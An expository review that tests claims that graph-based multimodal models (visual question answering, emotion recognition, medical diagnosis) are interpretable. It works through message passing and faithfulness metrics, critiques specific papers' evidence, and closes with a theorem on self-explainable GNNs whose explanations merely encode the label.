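# Are graph neural networks for multimodal reasoning interpretable? The claims and the evidence

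## Graph-based multimodal models and what it means to interpret them

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node of a graph as a vector (a list of numbers), which it updates repeatedly by combining it with the vectors of connected nodes. GNNs suit data that already form a network, such as molecules, citations or social contacts. Researchers also use them for multimodal fusion, which combines different kinds of input, such as images, text and sound, into one prediction. For example, a model that answers questions about photographs may treat the objects in the picture as nodes, while one that predicts disease may use patients.

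The people who build these models often call them interpretable because anyone can look at a drawing of nodes and edges, whereas no one can make sense of an ordinary neural network by looking at its millions of weights. Whether the drawing also makes the model's predictions understandable depends partly on what happens to information as it moves through the graph.

### Graphs and message passing

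Take a photograph of a dog, a person and a frisbee. An object detector draws a box around each, and each box becomes a node. Edges join nodes that stand in some relation: here dog and person, because they are side by side, and person and frisbee, because the person is holding it. No edge joins the dog and the frisbee. The adjacency matrix $A$ stores this pattern, with $a_{ij}=1$ where nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 elsewhere. In the order dog, person, frisbee:

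$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $A$ by itself gives a matrix whose non-zero entries mark pairs of nodes joined by a two-step path. The entry for dog and frisbee is 0 in $A$ but 1 in $A^2$. A two-layer network passes information along these two-step paths.

Every node starts with a vector that describes it. The network then revises all the vectors, layer by layer, through message passing: each node collects information from its neighbours and updates its own vector. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, write the general rule like this:

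$$h_i^{\ell+1}=\phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \bigoplus_{j\in N(i)}\psi\big(h_i^{\ell},h_j^{\ell},e_{ij}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of node $i$ at layer $\ell$, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function $\psi$ computes the message from neighbour $j$, using both nodes' vectors and any features $e_{ij}$ of the edge, such as its type. The operator $\bigoplus$ pools the messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their sum or mean. The function $\phi$ combines the pooled messages with the node's old vector to give the new one. Both $\psi$ and $\phi$ are usually small neural networks, and every node shares them.

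Many models weight the messages. An attention weight is a learned number that sets how much one node's information counts in another node's update:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i^{\top}k_j)}{\sum_{r\in N(i)}\exp(q_i^{\top}k_r)},\qquad h_i^{\ell+1}=\phi\Big(h_i^{\ell},\ \sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}\,W^{V}h_j^{\ell}\Big)$$

Learned matrices $W^Q$ and $W^K$ multiply the node vectors to give the query $q_i=W^{Q}h_i^{\ell}$ and the key $k_j=W^{K}h_j^{\ell}$. Their product $q_i^{\top}k_j$ is a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The fraction, called a softmax, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 over the neighbours, indexed by $r$. A third learned matrix, $W^V$, transforms the message from each neighbour. Layers often run several such calculations in parallel, each called a head.

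*Graph Attention Networks* (2017), which brought attention weights into GNNs, describes the coefficient for $i$ and $j$ as the importance of node $j$'s features to node $i$. This importance applies to one update of node $i$'s vector. The formula doesn't establish importance for the final prediction, though it is easy to read the coefficient that way.

### What happens to the dog

A small calculation shows the difficulty. Add the question "What will the dog chase?" as a fourth node that sends messages to all three regions and receives none. Let each node also keep part of its own vector. To make the mixing visible, leave out $W^V$ and $\phi$, so that each new vector is just a weighted average of old ones, and suppose the attention weights are these in both layers:

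| Node being updated | Weight on dog | Weight on person | Weight on frisbee | Weight on question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Person | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Frisbee | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one layer, half of the dog node's vector comes from the dog region. In the second layer, the dog node again takes 0.5 of its own vector, 0.3 of the person's and 0.2 of the question's. But the dog's and the person's vectors are now mixtures, so the dog region's share becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.31. The person's share is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.27. The frisbee, which has no edge to the dog, contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through the person node. The question contributes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.33.

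After two layers, the vector for the node labelled "dog" holds slightly more of the question than of the dog. A drawing of the graph still labels the node "dog", but people can't read the vector itself.

This sum is one row of a matrix product. El and colleagues multiply the attention matrices of successive layers in the same way to trace how one node attends to another through intermediate nodes. In a trained network, the shares are much harder to interpret than 0.31 or 0.09 because $W^V$ and $\phi$ also transform the vectors at every layer. The product of the attention matrices captures the routes between nodes and their weights, but not the information passed along them.

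Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) note in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that in a network with $L$ layers that passes messages only between neighbours, a node's vector can depend only on what lies within $L$ steps of it. For self-explainable GNNs, which pick an explanatory subgraph (the part of the input graph presented as the reason for a prediction) and then predict from it, they conclude that the predicting half should get the raw input features of the chosen nodes. The selecting half's internal vectors already contain information from the rest of the graph, so passing them on lets discarded nodes influence the prediction.

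### Ways of building a multimodal graph

*Multimodal learning with graphs* (Ektefaie, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2022) divides a graph-based multimodal model into four steps. The model identifies the entities that will be nodes, determines how they connect, passes messages along the connections, and combines the resulting vectors into the form the task needs. Models differ most in what they use as nodes.

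In visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, the nodes are usually regions of the image. *Learning Conditioned Graph Structures for Interpretable Visual Question Answering* (Norcliffe-Brown, Vafeias and Parisot, 2018) describes a model that builds a new graph of these regions for each question. An object detector supplies 36 boxes per image, each with 2,048 image features and four corner coordinates. The model appends the question's vector $q$ to each region's vector $v_n$ and passes the result through a small learned network $F$, giving $e_n=F([v_n\,\|\,q])$. The strength of the edge between regions $i$ and $j$ is $e_i^{\top}e_j$. Each region keeps only its strongest connections, 16 in the best configuration, and a softmax turns their strengths into weights. After two graph layers, the model takes the largest value in each position across all the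 regions, multiplies the result by $q$, and chooses among 3,000 common answers.

With 16 neighbours per region and two layers, a region's final vector can draw on a large part of the picture. Each region's starting vector is an average over a patch of a convolutional network's output, and values in that patch already depend on pixels outside the region's box.

Another design uses whole modalities as nodes. A model that judges a speaker's emotions might have one node each for the words, the face and the voice, plus nodes for each pair and for all three together. An edge weight controls how much one modality counts in a combination, such as the voice in the pair of voice and face. The graph has the same few nodes for every input, and it can show which modality the model weighted but not which word or facial expression.

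Other models start from a scene graph, a description of an image in which objects are nodes and relations such as "holding" are edges, and combine it with text. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2023) found two main ways of doing this among models that offer graphs as explanations, in *A Survey on Interpretable Cross-modal Reasoning*. Some models match the nodes of an image graph with the nodes of a graph built from the sentence, linking the word "frisbee" to the region of the image that shows the frisbee. Others fuse the two graphs and reason over the result. Some models also extend the scene graph with entries from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as pairs of entities joined by a named relation, for example that a frisbee is used for playing fetch. Other models combine a knowledge graph with text alone. They look up the entities mentioned in a question, retrieve the facts connected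 to them, and pass messages over those facts alongside the output of a language model.

In medicine, a node is often a patient. Ektefaie and colleagues give the example of a patient node that combines pathology slides with clinical notes. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes disease-prediction graphs that link patients with similar symptoms. Such an edge represents similarity on some measure rather than a physical relation like a hand on a frisbee, so a different measure would give different edges.

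### Given and learned graphs

A given graph is supplied as input, such as an annotated scene graph or a knowledge graph. A learned graph has edges or edge weights that the model computes, either during training or for each input. The question-specific edges of Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues are learned. Attention weights on an otherwise given graph are also learned, so one picture can show given edges with line thicknesses that represent learned weights. Some GNNs instead fix the weights by formula, commonly $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$. Those weights depend only on the shape of the graph, so they carry no information about what the model learned.

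Current models often start from a given graph and learn corrections to it. Xue and Wu (2026) review such methods in *Multimodal Graph Learning*. Their own model, ReCoG, adds a learned correction to each entry of the adjacency matrix and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Because the size of the correction stays below 1, the model can weaken a given edge almost to nothing but can never delete it. A drawing of the edges without their weights would therefore include connections that have almost no effect.

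A given graph also needs some suspicion, because somebody had to decide what counts as an edge. In the Reddit datasets that Xue and Wu examine, an edge joins two posts when the same user commented on both. The photo collection Flickr30k exists as two different graphs. One is built from annotations that connect image regions with phrases in the captions, and the other from computed similarity between feature vectors. The second graph is given in the sense that a GNN trained on it receives the edges as input, but those edges are the output of another model.

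In the same survey, which covers the field as of November 2026, Xue and Wu sort these models by where they combine the modalities with the graph. The simplest models merge each node's text and image vectors at the start and run an ordinary GNN on the merged vectors. Others process text and images in separate streams, which sometimes exchange information at every layer. Some change the graph's structure based on the nodes' content, and some incorporate the graph through the training objective. The newest models convert a node and its surroundings into text or special vectors, which a large multimodal language model uses to make the prediction.

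ReCoG is one of the models that exchange information between streams. It updates a node's text vector by adding up the neighbours' text vectors, the node's own image vector and the neighbours' image vectors. Xue and Wu point out that this amounts to ordinary message passing on a graph with two copies of every node, one for text and one for image. After one layer, the "text" copy already holds image information, so the problem with the dog's label also applies to the names of modalities. Their survey deals mainly with text and images attached to products, posts, videos and artworks, and does not cover knowledge graphs or healthcare graphs. They list as an open question how to explain a prediction in terms of both the modalities and the graph relations that contributed to it.

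### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers who call a graph-based model interpretable may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The weakest interpretability claim is that a model's graph can be displayed. This is true of nearly every model described above, because software can draw the nodes and edge weights. It requires only that the nodes have recognisable names.

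A much stronger claim is that the displayed parts caused the prediction. Suppose the model answers "the frisbee" and the drawing shows a thick edge between the person and the frisbee. If the answer stays the same after someone removes that edge, the edge did not produce it. The model may have answered from the question alone, since dogs in photographs often chase frisbees.

Another claim is that edges mean the relations they are named for. In an annotated scene graph, "holding" is a human judgement about the picture. In a learned graph, the edge is a number such as $e_i^{\top}e_j$, and any name for it comes from a person looking at examples afterwards. This claim can be true when the causal one is false, and vice versa. A model may carry a correctly labelled "holding" edge through every layer without using it, or rely heavily on an edge that corresponds to no relation anyone could name.

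The last claim is that someone who sees the display can understand the model or predict what it will do on a new input. Testing this requires an experiment with people, because even an entirely accurate display could be too complicated to follow, for instance if it has 36 boxes and several hundred lines.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The vocabulary for testing these claims comes largely from outside multimodal research. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about models that process text, but its central distinction between faithfulness and plausibility applies here unchanged. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation.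 The judge mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, with legal consequences.

Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's rules apply directly to graphs. The first is that people's opinions of an explanation measure its plausibility and cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. If a drawing connects the dog, the person and the frisbee in a sensible way, that is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. The second is that researchers should test a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" the same way they test a post-hoc explainer (a separate method that looks for the important nodes, edges or features of an already trained model). Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against all-or-nothing verdicts. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and it is more useful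 to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or type of input.

### Sufficiency and necessity

For GNNs, the usual way to measure faithfulness is to change the graph and watch the output. Call the input graph $G$, the explanatory subgraph $R$ and everything else $C$. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to $C$ alters the model's output, and strictly necessary if every change to $R$ does. A strictly faithful explanation is both. Since nobody can try every change, researchers sample some and compute graded scores:

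$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_R}[\Delta(G,G')]\big),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=1-\exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{G'\sim p_C}[\Delta(G,G')]\big)$$

The changed graph is $G'$. The distribution $p_R$ produces graphs that keep $R$ and alter $C$, while $p_C$ produces graphs that keep $C$ and alter $R$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the samples, and $\Delta$ measures how much the output changed. In the simplest version, $\Delta$ is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

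If altering the rest of the graph flips the answer in 10% of trials and altering the explanation flips it in 60%, sufficiency is $e^{-0.1}\approx 0.90$ and necessity is $1-e^{-0.6}\approx 0.45$. The overall faithfulness score is their harmonic mean, an average that leans towards the lower number, which is 0.60 here. With this simple $\Delta$, necessity can never exceed $1-e^{-1}\approx 0.63$, so a score that looks middling may be close to the highest possible.

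An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) use a toy classifier that answers "yes" to any graph with at least one edge. Given a triangle, a single edge is a sufficient explanation, because as long as it stays, the answer is "yes" whatever happens to the other two. It isn't necessary, because the other two edges still produce a "yes" without it. The multimodal equivalent would be a photograph of three dogs and the question "Is there a dog?" Any one dog is enough for the right answer, so the model could do without any particular one. A display that highlights one dog correctly shows what is sufficient for the answer, but it wrongly suggests that the model depends on that dog.

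The scores also depend on how the test changes the graph. Some tests set features to zero, some delete every edge outside the explanation, and some delete a random part of those edges. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues proved that an explanation can get the highest possible score under one choice and the lowest possible under another, so a faithfulness score means little unless the procedure is also reported. They also found a fault in several common measures of necessity. In a chain of nodes with a one-layer network, for example, only the nearest neighbour can influence the node being explained. One explanation contains just the edge to that neighbour, and another contains the entire chain. A test that deletes the whole explanation cuts the node off in both cases and gives both the same score, although nearly all of the longer explanation is irrelevant. Deleting the same number of edges from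 every explanation avoids this, because most deletions from the longer one remove irrelevant edges.

None of these measurements involve people, so they don't show whether anyone can use the explanation. Forward simulation tests this by showing participants the input and the explanation, but not the model, and asking them to guess the model's answer. A looser test is whether people do their own task better with explanations than without. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking success on the looser test as a sign of faithfulness. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had no part in any of the model's predictions.

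## What the models' authors offer as evidence

Between 2018 and 2021, several papers presented graph-based multimodal models as interpretable. They supported this claim mainly with drawings of the graph for a few inputs and the authors' descriptions of those drawings. Their experiments mostly measured accuracy. A gain in accuracy shows that the graph helps the model, but not that a line in the drawing represents a relation or that the model needed that line for its answer. Some papers from 2026 still argue the same way.

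### A new graph for each question

Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues tested their question-specific graph on VQA 2.0, a benchmark with about 1.1 million questions about photographs. They compared it with two simpler models. One connects each image region to the regions closest to it, whatever the question. The other has no graph and uses the question to weight the regions directly. These are the accuracies, in percent:

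| Model | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour graph | 61.00 | 79.35 | 41.63 | 49.70 |
| Attention, no graph | 61.90 | 79.87 | 42.48 | 50.95 |
| Learned graph | 66.18 | 82.91 | 47.13 | 56.22 |

The learned graph clearly improves accuracy, but whether it does so by connecting the right regions is less clear. The nearest-neighbour model is the only one of the three without attention, so it may be less accurate partly because it doesn't use the question to weight the regions. The researchers also varied the number of neighbours each region keeps. Accuracy was lower with fewer than 16 neighbours but stable from 16 to 32. With 32 neighbours out of 36 regions, almost every region connects to every other, so the choice of edges can't explain much of the gain, though the edge weights might.

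Those weights have a limitation that follows from the mathematics. Many relations have a direction: "dog chases cat" is different from "cat chases dog". The model stacks the regions' joint embeddings (the vectors $e_i$ that combine a region with the question) into a matrix $E$ and computes every edge score at once as $A=EE^{\top}$. This means that

$$A_{ij}=e_i^{\top}e_j=e_j^{\top}e_i=A_{ji}$$

For any one question, the score from the dog to the cat equals the score from the cat to the dog. Asking "Is the cat chasing the dog?" instead of "Is the dog chasing the cat?" changes the question vector and may change the scores, but they remain equal in both directions.

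The final weights are usually unequal, because the softmax normalises each region's scores over that region's own neighbours. Suppose the score between the dog and the cat is 2. The dog's only other neighbour is a ball, with a score of 2, and the cat's is a sofa, with a score of 0. Ignoring each region's edge to itself, the cat gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e^2)=0.5$ in the dog's update, while the dog gets $e^2/(e^2+e^0)\approx 0.88$ in the cat's. The difference comes entirely from the ball and the sofa. Without the ball, the cat's weight in the dog's update would rise to 1, although the score between the two animals would still be 2.

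Direction can enter through a separate part of the model that handles position. When region $i$ collects information from region $j$, the model also weights the message by where $j$ lies relative to $i$:

$$f_k(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_k(\rho_{ij},\theta_{ij})\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the distance between the centres of the two boxes, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle from $i$ to $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the softmax weight. The eight functions $w_k$ are Gaussian kernels, each of which gives high weight to regions near a learned distance and angle. If the cat is directly to the right of the dog, the angle from the dog to the cat is 0° and the angle from the cat to the dog is 180°. A kernel that favours nearby regions on the right therefore passes much of the cat's vector to the dog and little of the dog's to the cat.

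The model can therefore distinguish left from right, but position alone doesn't determine which animal is chasing the other. If the photograph is mirrored, the angles swap but the dog is still chasing the cat. To answer correctly, the network has to combine position with appearance, such as which way the animals are facing, and it does this in its hidden vectors. The lines in the published drawings show only the strength of each edge. Norcliffe-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per edge may be too simple for the relationships in a picture, and they suggest using a vector instead.

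Their drawings put heavier boxes around regions with strong connections, which they describe as where the network is "looking". In one photograph of a child, the heavy boxes and lines differ between a question about whether he will leave powdered sugar on his face and one about the colour of his hair. This shows that the graph depends on the question, but not that the regions in heavy boxes determined the answer. The model pools the regions by taking the largest value in each position, so a well-connected region may contribute little.

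The wrong answers are the most useful examples. When the model counts three players on a field instead of four, the highlighted boxes show which player it missed. The researchers attribute this and several other errors to the object detector, which sometimes draws a poor box or none at all. They could easily check this by drawing the missing box by hand and running the model again, but they don't report doing so. Another error is less helpful. Asked how many people are walking across a bridge, the model answers three, the number of people in the picture, although none of them is on a bridge. The highlighted people explain the number three, but the mistake concerns a relation, and the edges don't help explain it.

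### Chains of reasoning in scene graphs

The edges in annotated scene graphs already have names, so the interpretability claim is about how the model uses them. *An Empirical Study on Leveraging Scene Graphs for Visual Question Answering* (Zhang and Chao, 2019) applies a GNN to the scene graphs from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated images. After message passing, Zhang and Chao drew only the nodes and edges whose updated vectors had a large norm. In one example, "kite" and "holding" remain. They write that such pictures reveal "the underlying reasoning process".

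The length of a vector may indicate how much it influences the answer. The model averages all the node vectors, and separately all the edge vectors, before computing the answer, so a long vector shifts the average more than a short one. But the layers after the averaging can discard some directions entirely, and a long vector may point in one of them.

The accuracy figures are better evidence of how much the relations mattered. Choosing from seven possible answers, one version of the model scored 59.4% with the image and question but no scene graph, 61.3% when given the objects without the edges between them, and 62.5% with the full graph. Most of the gain therefore came from the objects and their attributes, which added 1.9 points, while the relations added a further 1.2. The average could hide a larger effect on questions that depend on a relation.

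*GraphVQA* (Liang, Jiang and Liu, 2021) makes the more specific claim that its model's intermediate states "reflect the model's reasoning". For the question "What is the red object left of the girl that is holding a hamburger?", the paper describes the model as moving from the hamburger to the girl and then to a red tray. The model converts the question into five instruction vectors and appends the next one to every node and edge before each round of message passing.

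The best version of GraphVQA answered 94.78% of questions correctly on GQA, a dataset of questions about images with annotated scene graphs. Accuracy was 41.07% with the questions alone and 19.63% with the scene graphs alone, so the model needs both. However, neither its training nor its architecture requires it to go from hamburger to girl to tray. It is trained only on final answers, and every node can send messages in every round, unlike in models that pick out a subgraph and answer from that. Before the first instruction, an encoding step also averages information from each node's neighbours, so the girl's node may already contain information about the hamburger when the supposed chain begins. The experiments compare final answers by question type and length, but they don't examine the intermediate states.

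### Weights on whole modalities

Papers on models of speech and emotion make a different claim, about which modality the model relied on. *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset and a graph for studying this. The dataset, CMU-MOSEI, contains 23,453 spoken sentences from YouTube videos by 1,000 speakers. Three people rated each sentence for sentiment and six emotions.

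The graph, called the Dynamic Fusion Graph, has the single-modality, pair and three-way nodes described earlier, plus an output node. Each modality or combination has an edge to every larger combination that contains it and to the output. This gives 19 edges: two into each pair node, six into the three-way node and seven into the output. Every edge has an "efficacy", a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the vector travelling along it. A small network computes all 19 efficacies from the language, vision and sound nodes, and recomputes them as the video goes on.

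Zadeh and colleagues show the efficacies over time for four clips. In the two clips where the speaker's face was uninformative or contradicted the other modalities, the efficacies on paths from vision were low. Efficacies on paths that join language and sound were high in almost every case, while those on paths running directly from language or sound to the output were consistently low. They infer that the output depends little on any single modality, and that the graph has learned regularities of human communication, such as the close tie between words and intonation.

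The rest of the network undermines part of this reading. The final prediction uses the graph's output, which passes through a memory, but it also directly uses the outputs of three recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step), one each for language, vision and sound. Language can therefore affect the prediction without passing through the low-efficacy edge. The fused vector also feeds back into those three networks at each step, so after the first moments of a clip, the node labelled "language" can contain information from the speaker's voice and face.

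The efficacies also have no fixed scale. The efficacy $\alpha$ multiplies a vector $x$, and the next trained layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$. Since $W(\alpha x)=(\alpha W)x$, an efficacy of 0.2 with weights five times as large gives the same output as an efficacy of 1. An efficacy that stays the same across clips therefore doesn't show how strong the connection is, and the supposed regularities of communication are all efficacies of this kind. Changes between clips are more informative, because fixed weights can't cancel them out. The observation about vision is therefore better supported, although it rests on four clips and no experiment tested it by switching off an edge.

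Accuracy doesn't show how much the model relies on fusion either. In classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the full model scored 76.9%, the best earlier multimodal model 76.4%, and the best language-only model 74.3%. Since words alone were enough to come within three points of the full model, a model could score well with very little fusion.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) proposes a more direct test, which replaces one modality with a neutral substitute, such as a blank image or an empty text, and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the explanation. If the prediction changes sharply without the image but the explanation gave the image almost no importance, the explanation omits a dependency. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation should show that the image played no part. For the Dynamic Fusion Graph, the test would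 mean muting the sound in many clips and checking whether the predictions changed most where the efficacies on sound were high.

Mai, Hu and Xing (2020), in *Modality to Modality Translation*, offer a similar display, which they say they made "to prove graph fusion's interpretability". It is a grid in which each row is a test clip and each column shows the weight of one node. Their graph has three single-modality nodes, three pair nodes and six three-way nodes. Separate networks process each modality without feedback from the fused result, so the sound node contains only sound. In this respect the graph is cleaner than the Dynamic Fusion Graph.

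They observe that language has the largest weight in most clips. They also observe that the two pairs containing language have larger weights than the pair of vision and sound, and suggest that this may be because language plays a huge role in the pairs. But the model doesn't learn the pair weights separately. It calculates them from the single-modality weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ by a fixed formula:

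$$\hat{\alpha}_{12}=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{S_{12}+0.5}$$

Here $S_{12}$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar the two modalities' vectors are. A softmax then makes the three pair weights add up to 1. Suppose language has a weight of 0.9, sound 0.5 and vision 0.4, and all the similarities are 0.1. The pair weights are then 0.44 for language and sound, 0.37 for language and vision, and 0.19 for vision and sound. The pairs that include language rank first because language had the largest weight. For any input, the pairs that include the modality with the largest weight will rank first, whatever information the pair nodes contain, unless the similarities differ enough to change the order.

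Among the three-way nodes, those formed from two pairs dominate, while those formed from a pair and a single modality have very little weight. Mai and colleagues say this surprised them, and conclude that it proves the need to combine pairs with pairs. That conclusion would follow if removing the nodes formed from two pairs hurt the model, but in their experiments they instead remove the adversarial training, the classifier and the decoder, which all belong to an earlier stage. They also replace the whole graph with other fusion methods. On the CMU-MOSI dataset, the graph scored 81.38%, simple concatenation 80.19% and the Dynamic Fusion Graph 79.92%. The difference between the graph and concatenation is about nine clips out of 752.

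Even correct node weights would not fully explain the model's decision. The model joins the results for single modalities, pairs and triples into one vector and passes it to another network, which makes the decision. The display doesn't show how much that network uses each of the three parts.

### Similar claims since 2024

A picture can also show a pattern that the training procedure put there. To detect unusual events in surveillance video, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Expansion of Graph Operators for Multi-Modal Feature Fusion*, build one graph from visual features and another from automatic captions, then fuse them. Each node is a short clip, and the edges represent similarities between clips. They call the result an "interpretable graph space" and show that, after fusion, clips of abnormal events have fewer connections to each other. They explain in the caption that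 a term in the training objective encourages this. The picture therefore shows that the term worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model discovered how abnormal events differ from normal ones. The main experiments measure detection performance, model size and training time, not interpretability.

The edges in *Multimodal Structure Learning* (2026) have a more definite meaning. They represent partial correlations, which measure how far two quantities vary together after accounting for all the others. The paper's claims about the nodes are looser. It says that nodes come to detect recognisable things, such as "animal body", and treats maps that highlight the heads and wings of birds as validation that its method improves interpretability. Those maps are plausible, but a test of faithfulness would cover the highlighted wings and check whether the model still recognised the bird.

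*MRC-GAT* (Khalvandi, Izadi and Chalechale, 2026) classifies people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. The model builds three graphs that connect similar people, one each for similarity in risk factors, cognitive test scores and brain scans. It weights neighbours by attention, and a learned gate sets how much each graph counts. Accuracy was 96.87% on one dataset and 92.31% on another.

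The interpretability analysis consists of a heat map of the gates and three drawings in which thicker lines mean more attention. The heat map covers ten episodes, which are small groups containing ten labelled patients from each class and one person to diagnose. The gates vary between episodes, and Khalvandi and colleagues take this to confirm that the model balances its sources and doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. That doesn't follow, because doctors diagnose Alzheimer's partly through cognitive tests, so a model could do well on the test scores alone. Variation in the gate for brain scans wouldn't rule this out, because the problem of scale that affects the efficacies also affects the gates. Removing each source in turn would show how much the diagnoses depended on it, but the analysis doesn't include this.

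The drawings of attention between patients are also limited because each patient's neighbours come from the 30 or so people who happen to be in the same episode. A different sample could connect the same patient to entirely different people. A doctor who saw a thick line to another patient would need to know whether the diagnosis would stay the same with a different sample.

Claims like these can also appear in general descriptions of the field. *Multimodal Fusion and Vision-Language Models* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot vision, lists "good interpretability" among the advantages of fusion with GNNs but cites no test of it.

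### The case for an explicit graph

There is a good argument for these models, but it supports only the narrower claim that a graph makes a model easier to examine. When a model merges text, image and sound into one long vector, a critic has very little to examine, because no single number in the vector corresponds to sound or to the link between two objects. A graph provides intermediate quantities that keep the same position and definition from one input to the next, so people can compare them, change them and find mistakes in them. Several of the objections above were possible only because these quantities exist. For example, a reader can see from $A=EE^{\top}$ that the edge scores have no direction, and can calculate how Mai and colleagues' pair weights depend on their single-modality weights.

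The fusion method of Ding and colleagues shows how precise this can be. If two clips have visual similarity $s$ and text similarity $t$, the strength of the fused edge between them is

$$G=\sum_{p=0}^{P}\sum_{q=0}^{Q}A_{pq}\,s^{p}t^{q}$$

where the coefficients $A_{pq}$ are learned. Anyone with the coefficients can work out exactly how much each term contributes to an edge, and how the edge would change if the captions were less similar. This is an exact account of the fused graph. It stops short of the prediction, which comes from a further two-layer network.

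*Graph Memory* (2025) goes further by keeping the modalities apart until the end. It builds a separate graph for each modality, obtains a result from each, and combines the results according to how reliable they are. If the image graph and the text graph point to different answers, the system reports the disagreement so a person can investigate. The modality labels stay accurate because no information crosses between the graphs. However, the model can't use combinations of features from different modalities. Mai and colleagues object to late fusion in general because these features never interact. For example, a smile that reverses the meaning of a sentence is hard to detect if one part of the model processes only the smile and another only the sentence.

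When edges are defined by a measurement, graphs can also be compared across datasets. In *Lluna* (2026), the nodes are nine existing models, three for each modality, and an edge measures how compatible two models' predictions are on the training data. On MELD, a dataset for recognising emotions in conversation, the graph has nine edges within modalities and only two between them. On ADNI, which combines two kinds of brain scan with clinical data, all 36 possible edges are present, and those between modalities have average strengths of 0.76 to 0.80. The edges don't show which modality the combined system relies on, which *Lluna* analyses separately.

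## What can be proved about explanations built into a model

In the models described so far, nothing forces the prediction to depend on the part of the graph that a reader looks at. Researchers designed self-explainable GNNs to remove this weakness. Such a model has two parts:

$$f(G)=g(e(G))$$

The extractor $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and outputs an explanatory subgraph $R=e(G)$. The classifier $g$ receives only $R$ and outputs the prediction. Both are usually GNNs, and they are trained together. The extractor gives each node or edge a score between 0 and 1, and $R$ consists of the nodes or edges that score above a threshold or the few with the highest scores.

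Training rewards correct predictions and penalises large explanations. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), which introduced a widely used model called GSAT, argues against fixing the size in advance. The groups of atoms that make a molecule soluble are all small, for example, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons. GSAT instead charges for every score that departs from a baseline $r$:

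$$\mathcal{L}+\lambda\sum_{u}\Big[p_u\log\frac{p_u}{r}+(1-p_u)\log\frac{1-p_u}{1-r}\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error, $p_u$ is the score of node $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A node with score $r$ adds nothing to the sum, and a node with score 1 adds $\log(1/r)$.

This design limits what the classifier can use, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the whole model. If the classifier receives only the person, the frisbee and the "holding" edge, it can't have used the dog. But the extractor receives the whole graph, and its choice of what to pass on can itself carry information. Passing on only raw input features keeps discarded nodes from leaking through internal vectors, but it doesn't prevent them from leaking through that choice.

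### Explanations that only encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, proved that a self-explainable GNN can be optimal by its own training objective while its explanations consist entirely of irrelevant nodes. Their Theorem 1 assumes that every graph has exactly one correct label, $\phi(G)$, that the extractor is "hard", meaning its scores are either 1 or a fixed low value, and that every explanation has at least one node. It also assumes that the data contain an anchor set, which has one node $z_y$ for each possible label $y$. All of these nodes appear in every graph, so their presence gives no information about the label.

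Under these conditions, the following pair achieves the lowest possible expected value of the training objective:

$$e(G)=z_{\phi(G)},\qquad g(z_y)=y$$

The extractor predicts the label from the whole graph and outputs the anchor node that stands for that label. The classifier then converts the node back into the label.

In the proof for GSAT, every prediction is correct, so the classification error is zero. One node has score 1 and the others have score $r$, so the penalty is $\lambda\log(1/r)$. An explanation must contain at least one node, so no hard extractor can do better. The classifier can be a single linear layer, which is enough to distinguish between the two possible anchor nodes.

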